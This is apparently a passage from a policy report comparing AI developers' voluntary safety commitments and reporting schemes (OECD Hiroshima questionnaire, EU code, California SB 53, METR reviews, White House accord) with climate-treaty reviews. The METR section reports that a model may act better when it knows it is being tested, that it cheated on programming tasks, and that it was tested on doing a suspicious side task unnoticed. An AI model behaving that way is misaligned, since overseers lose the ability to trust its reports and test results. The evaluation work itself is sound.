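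Anthropic made the most consequential change. It published its first framework in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause development unilaterally if the company could not make a model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues contrast the extensive reasoning Anthropic published for this decision with the unexplained changes at the other two companies.

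Anthropic had already made part of the argument in version 2.2, where it wrote that it might lower its requirements if a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. A company that stops alone bears all the losses, while the danger remains if others continue. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the related point that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage against a careless one.

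The objection is that if every company measures its risk against the others, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for all. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some of the companies cited their competitors. Its reviewers called this moving the goalposts.

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Developing countries' conditional climate targets are similar, but reviewers can ask those governments to state their conditions. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

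Whether Anthropic's change broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. The promise to stop when no safeguard is enough makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that the same text lets it change its approach, and that it gave its reasons as required. If so, it kept its promise to explain itself but withdrew much of what that promise was meant to support. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore the pledge, yet in the same index the institute's experts raised the company's grade for safety frameworks from a C+ to a B-, crediting the document's detail and commitment to outside audits.

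## The OECD questionnaire for AI developers under the Hiroshima Process

Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has invited AI developers to answer the same questions about how they manage risk, and it publishes their answers on its website. This is close to the common reporting that countries do under the Paris Agreement, but companies choose whether to take part, and no expert team reviews their answers.

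The questionnaire grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 started at its summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. That December, G7 ministers adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include assessing risks before release, reporting publicly on what a system can and cannot do, and investing in security. In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how companies applied the code, and asked the OECD to work out how to do this. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft that year, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The final version opened on 7 February 2025, and the OECD (2025) asked for the first reports by 15 April.

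### Thirty-nine questions

The first version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections.

| Section | Questions | What the company describes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it classifies risks and tests for them, and whether outside experts help |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | What it does about the risks, and how it protects data and models |
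| Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems' abilities, limits and test results |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it manages risk internally and shares information about incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | How users can recognise AI systems and their output |
| Safety research | 4 | What research it does or pays for |
| Human and global interests | 4 | How it supports education and development goals |

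Companies answered 38 of the 39 questions in free text of any length. The other was a yes-or-no question about whether they use incident reports to identify risks. The OECD did not ask for test results or any other measurements in any of the questions.

The questionnaire takes about three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, whereas Mauritius needed five months for its climate report. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes how staff at the Japanese telecoms company KDDI worked even faster by giving the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. The staff then checked the drafts. This is a sensible way to save work, but a report written this way can only bring together what the company has already published.

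The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. According to a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026), it keeps the seven sections, changes some of the questions and combines multiple choice with free text. Companies that develop models, build applications or use AI in their operations can now focus on the questions that suit their role. The OECD (2026) wanted to make reporting easier, especially for small and medium-sized companies, and to cover newer technology such as AI agents.

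### What the OECD checks

An organisation can report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that these conditions exclude organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima Process. One of the 13 is the United Arab Emirates, so G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which both signed the Seoul commitments, could not take part.

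Under OECD rules, staff check that a submitting organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. Staff do not assess the substance of the answers, and the organisation itself attests to their accuracy. "Not applicable" counts as an answer, as does a link to the organisation's website. Climate reviewers, by contrast, can challenge a government's choice of notation key, such as "NA" for "not applicable".

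The rules give the OECD some powers that could support a review. It may ask for unpublished evidence, or for an extra report before the next one is due. It can also remove an organisation from its page of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. But nobody is assigned to look for inaccuracies, so the OECD would probably learn of one only from a journalist or researcher.

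An organisation can also lose its place on the page if it goes more than a year without reporting. The OECD's wording on this is inconsistent, because its rules require a report at least every 12 months, while its announcement of version 2.0 only invites organisations to update their reports annually.

### More reports, but not from frontier developers

The OECD has published 60 reports in two rounds. These figures come from its list as it stood on 30 November 2026:

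| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| From organisations reporting for the first time | 25 | 19 |
| From organisations in France | 0 | 10 |
| From Seoul signatories | 5 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI) | 5 (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and, very probably, Google) |

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, which probably explains the ten French reports. One came from RATP, which runs the Paris metro. A South Korean preparatory school has reported in both rounds. The OECD wanted this variety of organizations, but the number of frontier developers reporting has not grown, because Cohere joined and Amazon did not report again.

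Six of the twenty Seoul signatories have ever filed a report, while twelve have published a safety framework. Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Naver all have frameworks and are based in eligible countries, but none has filed a report. No Chinese developer has filed one either, and China is not an OECD member.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round reported again, counting Google. The other nine, which include Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had all gone more than a year without a new report by the end of November 2026. Those that reported again also had long gaps between reports. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in April 2025, and their next reports appeared on 2 October 2026, when the OECD published 31 at once. The OECD had been rewriting the questionnaire between the rounds, which reasonably excuses one late round.

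More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to complete the new version of the questionnaire, but only about 20 of them had done so six months later. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic answered two questions

The first version has no direct question about risk thresholds. The closest is question 1a, which covers how the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Question 1f covers whether and how it uses independent outside expertise to assess risks. The table compares the answers in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with those in Anthropic's report of the same title (2025), both dated 15 April 2025.

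| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying risks (1a) | A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. | See the "Risk Identification" section of the company's website. |
| Outside expertise (1f) | Yes, as described under question 1c. That answer names the American and British AI safety institutes and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. It adds that more than 100 outside testers tried GPT-4o before its launch. | See the website's sections on risk assessments and on monitoring after release. |

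In its answers, OpenAI says that it ties different decisions to two levels of capability, and says who has tested its models. The answers do not define what a model must be able to do to count as "High", or give the testers' results. OpenAI refers readers to the documents it publishes with each model for some of those results.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both set capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues scored them almost equally. The answers in the table differ because the companies filled in the form differently. Thirty-three of Anthropic's 39 answers do little more than direct the reader to its website. Someone who read only these answers could wrongly conclude that only OpenAI had thresholds.

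Answering this way is defensible because companies have made overlapping promises to several governments, and one well-kept website can cover them all. An entry on Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, for example, lists the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and two other pledges as related. Repeating the same text in a separate form for each would be tedious, and the copies might become inconsistent.

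The drawback of answering with a link is that the company can change the page at any time. A reader who follows a link from Anthropic's 2025 report finds the current text, which may differ from the text when Anthropic filed. Answers written out in full stay on the OECD's website, so readers can compare one year with the next, although the changes to the questions in 2026 will make this harder.

The reports vary as much in length as in style. Anthropic's runs to 10 pages, Google's to 28, OpenAI's to 30 and Microsoft's to 60, according to an appendix by Brookings (2026). The longer reports are not necessarily more useful for judging severe risks. For example, OpenAI's answer about working with others on "systemic risks" covers child protection and election integrity as well as biological threats.

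Readers can compare mostly whether companies report having a practice, such as a bug bounty or outside testing. They would have to find information in other documents to compare how strict the companies' thresholds are, how much access the testers had, or whether the safeguards worked.

### What the OECD concluded from the answers

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in September 2025. The OECD's online summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings. Developers of highly capable models reported using thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced ways of testing for them. Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish documentation for their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly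 through contracts. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few have adopted technical labels such as watermarks.

Several participants also told the OECD that preparing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is believable, and some governments gained similar benefits from preparing their climate reports. It may be the scheme's best-supported benefit, because companies are well placed to know whether their own departments communicate better.

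The OECD (2025) went further in its press release, announcing that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The companies had described such steps in their reports, but nobody had checked the descriptions, so the analysis could not establish whether the developers had taken them.

### Vague answers and vague questions

The most thorough independent assessment is by Bogen and colleagues, who come mainly from two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, interviewed people who had designed or used the questionnaire, and collected 110 survey responses.

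The main criticism of the reports is that they are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models, so two answers to the same question can describe different things. Most organisations also did not separate current practices from those they planned or were still testing. They described *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or other results that would show how well their defences worked.

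Large developers have the staff to answer in detail, yet some gave less specific answers than smaller firms and relied on links to documents they control. Bogen and colleagues suggest that intense public scrutiny may make these companies more careful about what they disclose. They also blame the questions, many of which take the form "Does your organization do X?" A company can answer that it has a privacy policy without explaining how it keeps personal details out of its training data. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also attributed part of the wide variation in the answers to the unstructured form.

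The assessment's survey recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents were probably more interested in AI governance than most. Even so, about half knew the questionnaire only in outline. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by publication. These ties are less worrying because the assessment was not lenient toward large companies.

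Version 2.0 responds to much of this criticism. It separates developers from users of AI, and its multiple-choice questions should make it easier to count how many companies follow a given practice. But a count of companies that tick "yes" for outside testing won't show whether the testers had a month with full access or an afternoon with the public version. According to a notice above the 2026 reports, the OECD still does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication.

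### The objection to ranking, and proposals for discussion

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and suggested scoring or ranking the reports, but the idea met with objections. Participants told the OECD that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. Ema and colleagues also tell companies that the reports are not for scoring or ranking, and that readers value an admission that something is "not yet implemented".

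Ranking the reports could discourage honesty, because a company that admits to a gap could easily score below one that hides the same gap, especially if the scorer has only the reports to go on. This objection doesn't apply to reviews without rankings. Climate reviewers give no grades, and South African officials were open with them about missing data. A reviewer who could ask OpenAI to define "High", or ask Anthropic to copy the relevant text into its answer, would make the reports more comparable without ranking the companies.

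Nobody has added a review of that kind. Bogen and colleagues propose a smaller step, in which companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was, when they examined them, and what they found. Readers would then know which answers rest on the company's word alone. The proposal does not require an audit, so a company that has none would presumably report that.

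Discussion among participants has also been limited. The OECD's summary of the first round suggested regular workshops where companies could exchange good practices. In February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi, the OECD held a public session on the questionnaire with the Japanese government, Microsoft and Infosys, an Indian technology company. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, the session lasted 55 minutes and covered how to align national policies with shared expectations of transparency. Two of the four hosts had filed reports, but the session was not set up for others to question them about their answers in the way that governments question each other in Bonn.

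The OECD plans another analysis, covering reports it received by 1 September 2026. It calls this an analytical review, but its first analysis discussed companies mostly as a group, much as the climate secretariat's synthesis discusses governments. Under the Paris Agreement, experts also review each government's report, but developers' reports receive no equivalent review.

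## Reviews of AI developers' risk reports by regulators, auditors and outside evaluators

Nobody checks what AI developers tell the OECD, but some of their other reports go to reviewers who can see more than the published text. The European Union and California require such reports by law. Anthropic has let the evaluator METR examine unpublished evidence behind its risk assessments. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors.

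| Arrangement | Who reviews | What the public sees | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary, if one is needed to deal with the risk | A fine or a recall of the model |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, but no expert team for each report | The safety framework and a report on each new model, but not incident reports | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
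| Outside review at Anthropic | An organisation that Anthropic selects | The risk report and the review, without confidential details | Public criticism |
| White House accord | An auditor that the company hires | Not specified | Not specified |

### Model reports for the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for the most advanced. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter covers severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional and that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways.

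Before a signatory puts an advanced model on the European market, it must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the law firm BCLP, this report describes the severe risks the company has identified, how it analysed them and what it has done about them. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

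The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Officials who can recall an AI model have much broader powers than climate reviewers, who are not allowed to judge whether a country's target is adequate. To decide on a recall, officials have to judge whether the model's safeguards are good enough. If they have access to the model, they can also test a safeguard themselves, which could expose a false report.

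The weak point is that signatories have to publish only summaries of their model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Italy had published its HFC-23 emissions figure, so Empa could show that it was wrong. If the AI Office overlooks an error in a confidential model report, outsiders will have little chance of finding it.

### California's reports and the power to verify them

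California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. It also sends the office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

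California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. A voluntary promise made at Seoul can therefore become enforceable once a company writes it into its framework. However, the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small for large developers, which the law defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

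SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor's, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required third-party audits, according to Lawfare. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general write detailed rules. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the legislature.

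Critics wanted a minimum standard. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group also argued that a federal agency should be able to set and enforce standards. The case for California's approach is that officials who set standards early may choose the wrong ones, and Newsom had complained that SB 1047 did not fit the pace of technological change.

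*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US research organisation, assesses the law a year after it passed. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while officials have the power to verify their claims. It treats some basic choices as still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports, and concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. So far the law specifies what companies must write in much more detail than how anyone will check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

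Private lawsuits might do some of the checking. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a security incident involving its AI agents. The plaintiffs accuse the company of breaking a law against computer intrusion, and cite SB 53 to argue that the company cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defense. Unlike readers of a company's public framework, a court can order the company to hand over internal documents.

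### What METR found behind an Anthropic survey

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are AI's closest equivalent to a published expert review. One of them covered the risk that AI could automate research and development, which might advance AI or weapons technology faster than governments and companies could respond. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model.

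Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

METR started work on 6 March, according to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave a small team the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up its research. The two organisations discussed the material in a shared Slack channel. For each major claim, METR considered whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR could classify a problem as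 minor, significant or critical. "Critical" meant that the problem would probably affect the main conclusion.

The survey had several faults:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 per cent, the result would have looked the same as if they had all thought it was 1 per cent.
- Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers already implied a low risk. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.
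- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50 per cent and one unclear answer.

METR also questioned the argument itself. Anthropic had ruled out full automation of research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without it. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction.

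METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. Months of safe public use are reasonable evidence about a model that is already out, but a company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a new one.

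On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The first assessed the report as it stood. The second assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections and left out the significant issue about the missing answer and a minor one about wording. METR (2026) published both in May and recommended that readers use the first. This mattered because the second rated Anthropic's presentation of the evidence as sufficient before the company had published the correction.

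### Five redactions and two dozen questions

METR had more access for an earlier review, which covered the risk that Opus 4.6 would itself sabotage research or help bring about a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its full report in February, including five passages it withheld from the public.

METR judged that publishing the passages Anthropic withheld would have had some downside for the company and told the public little more about the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage, and it suggested a more accurate label for another. When a government marks a climate figure as confidential, readers of the table learn only that the figure exists, whereas METR's readers also learned whether an outsider thought anything important was being withheld.

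METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and Anthropic revised the report. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Its remaining concerns included the possibility that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested and behaved better as a result. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly 100 per cent of the use of its programming tool, Claude Code, instead of 10 per cent, but Anthropic was not obliged to do so.

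Anthropic sometimes revealed new problems in its private answers to METR. One test measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the test had methodological flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

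METR also had evidence that did not come from Anthropic. On its own programming tasks, it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not tested the two models in the same way. The review was stronger in this respect than the usual climate review, whose experts rarely have their own measurements.

### When Anthropic has to allow a review

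In the July 2026 version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly released models and any internal model that poses much greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must also explain where the company's safeguards differed from those described in the last report, and which published safety goals the company missed. Readers can therefore follow a promise from one report to the next, although GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company does not treat these goals as hard commitments.

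An outside review is compulsory only if a model in the report has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trustees decide whether the omissions are that serious. The company had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, so it was not required to invite METR.

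Since April 2026, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have been able to request a review themselves, and Anthropic has needed their approval for its choice of reviewer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trustees had not requested a review of the report published in August, and he urges them to do so next time.

The terms of a compulsory review are generous to reviewers. They receive the whole report except passages that Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. But the timetable is not very realistic. Anthropic will ask reviewers for public comments within 30 days, and METR took 52 days to produce its final review of a single section of the February report. Anthropic can divide the work among several reviewers, which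 would help if it can find enough of them.

METR has also tried writing the risk report itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The report states that, except where METR noted otherwise, the companies had removed no information important to its conclusions. Because METR reviewed all four companies over the same four weeks, their practices should be easier to compare than if each company had written its own report and chosen what to discuss.

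### Auditors by the end of December

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It has four substantive points in fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies would introduce "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they were working. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

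The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, and each leaves important details open.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's authority to delay or stop a model |
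| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and publish, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | How detailed the plan must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same for every company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

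The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors need a standard to audit against. If each company writes its own, a clean audit may show only that the company met a low standard.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, it was to assess whether a company's controls worked. According to the White House's December statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the auditor are both to "monitor model safety". An audit tests work that someone else has done, so an auditor that also did the continuous work of monitoring inside the company would be auditing itself.

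These gaps might be excusable in an agreement that is only two months old. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. But the audits will provide little evidence for such a law if only the boards see the results.

### Who should choose the reviewer

METR's reviews provide evidence for both sides of the dispute over whether a company should choose its own reviewer. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence as inadequate, so a reviewer that depends on a company for access can still be candid. Anthropic may also have answered more freely because it trusted METR. Trump made a practical argument too, saying it was "very hard" for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

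Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. The only change it obtained was to one minor issue in the sabotage review, which METR reworded to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. A veto can still influence a reviewer who knows about it while writing. METR was partly protected because it could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR describes the veto as part of the pilot phase and wants companies in future reviews to be able to remove only sensitive information.

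Payment creates a different kind of dependence. Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organisations that have a financial interest in the company. As an example of reviewers to avoid, it gives teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that example would not rule out a firm that earned 80 per cent of its income from AI developers. The White House accord calls for an "independent" auditor without defining the word. It also lacks two safeguards found in financial auditing, where companies likewise hire and pay their auditors. Financial auditors work to accounting standards that their clients did not write, and regulators can punish them for bad work.

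The European Commission's code requires independent evaluators to test the most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The company chooses the evaluator, although the AI Office can ask questions about the choice.

Another option is to have someone other than the developer choose the reviewers, as the climate secretariat does for each national report. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a similar arrangement, in which an industry body would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American securities industry's self-regulator for brokers. A single developer could not easily replace such a body with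 a more lenient one, but the developers might jointly keep its standards low.

Whoever chooses the reviewers will have few people to choose from, and many of them move between developers, regulators and research groups. Ziosi and her co-authors disclose that one of the writers of *Trust but Verify* has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at the California office that receives the companies' incident reports. All three moved after finishing their work on the report, so the moves are not evidence of bias, but they do suggest that a rule against any past or future tie to a developer would exclude many of the people able to do the reviews. Shorter bans, such as a year's wait before a reviewer can join the company under review, would exclude fewer.

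## Which parts of the climate system would work for AI commitments

Writers who call for an "AI Paris Agreement" focus mostly on the climate treaty's self-chosen targets, and their critics mostly object to those targets. Both sides say less about the treaty's reporting and reviews, although companies have already made AI pledges and still lack a regular system for reporting on them.

### Proposals and their critics

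Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, makes the most direct proposal in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, which she wrote for Project Syndicate in 2026 and Pearls and Irritations also published. She admires how the treaty combines voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement and mutual pressure. Because the United States and China distrust each other, she would add testing, limits and verification like those in nuclear weapons agreements. Independent testers would examine the riskiest models, and political bodies could impose consequences on anyone who ignored a commitment. The Paris Agreement has no such testers or consequences, so Palacio would keep its pledges but replace its gentle review.

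Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* gives the historical case for letting each member choose its own target. Kyoto's members negotiated their targets together, which probably discouraged the United States from joining, whereas Paris attracted more than 190 Parties. But governments that choose their own targets can promise too little, leave the effort to others, and go easy on each other to avoid drawing attention to their own failures. The article adds that most experts who compare AI with climate would rather copy the IPCC than a treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also uses the climate regime mainly as a model for scientific support and regularly updated rules.

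Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, objects that it took governments 21 years of climate conferences to reach an agreement whose core provisions on cutting emissions are non-binding. He wants them to start negotiating binding AI agreements before experts agree on how large the risks are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI may need new institutions because it develops faster than climate policy had to develop and its competitive stakes are more immediate. These are good reasons not to wait for a treaty, but they are weaker objections to a reporting system, which could start with pledges companies have already made.

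The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests a stricter approach, with tradable permits for computing power enforced by random audits and escalating penalties. Developers could lower their costs by investing in evaluation, security and safeguards. The scheme is closer to Kyoto's carbon trading than to Paris. Its advantage is that officials can count computing power, but the count doesn't show what a model can do.

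Governments and companies took a small step towards common reporting on 9 November 2026, when they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) at a meeting hosted by the French president. The declaration, which is unrelated to the climate treaty, commits them to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format" and to create a public repository. It doesn't define the format, set a date for the first findings or specify who will check them.

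Even its membership is unclear. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

None of these texts specifies what an AI developer would enter in a table or when reviewers would respond. The solutions and worked example below are therefore hypothetical unless attributed to someone.

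### No tonne of AI risk

Governments can convert every greenhouse gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and add up the results. AI developers have no common unit even for a single danger. According to METR, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm people with low to medium resources could cause compared with a baseline without generative AI. A model could cross one of these thresholds and not the other.

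The inventory is therefore a poor template, but the progress tables for NDCs already cover pledges that have no common unit. Developers could likewise choose an indicator for each risk threshold and report its starting and latest values. Readers could then follow one company over time, but they couldn't add up or rank different companies' figures.

Developers could also describe their tests in a standard way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with a three-page template. The standard covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. Completed templates would help a reader see when one company had tested its model less thoroughly than another, though they would not make different tests equivalent. *What do model reports say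 about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to find out which recommendations would be hard to follow.

Tiers like the IPCC's could also limit the cost. METR describes three kinds of evidence that Anthropic used for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model: a set of biology questions, tests of whether the model could automate part of acquiring a pathogen, and trials in which novices used the model. These could become three tiers, from cheapest to most expensive. A developer could use the cheapest for a model far below a threshold and would need a trial for a model close to it, just as governments should use better methods for their largest sources of emissions. A higher tier can still give a wrong answer, as happened with Australia's coal mines.

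### Fast releases and competing companies

A climate review can take 12 months, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model in the report. Deadlines for AI reviews should therefore run from the model's release and allow weeks for each step instead of months.

AI reporting rules would also need updating more often than the climate rules. Governments adopted the UNFCCC guidelines in 2018 and must begin their first review of them by 2028. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any AI standard to need revisiting within a year or two. But when rules change that often, readers can't compare one report with the next.

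Speed also matters because nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer publishes them and people copy them, which can happen at once. By contrast, if a climate review overlooks a methane leak, the country emits too much only until someone finds it. A review of a dangerous model therefore has to start before release day.

The reports would also come from companies rather than governments. Governments question each other under the Paris Agreement, but a company that questioned a rival might be looking for commercial secrets or a way to embarrass it. Governments could question the companies instead. Their questions might be tougher, because they would not have to answer questions about models of their own. But a government might still hold back if it wants a company's investment, buys its products or sees it as a national champion.

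### Secret evidence and missing institutions

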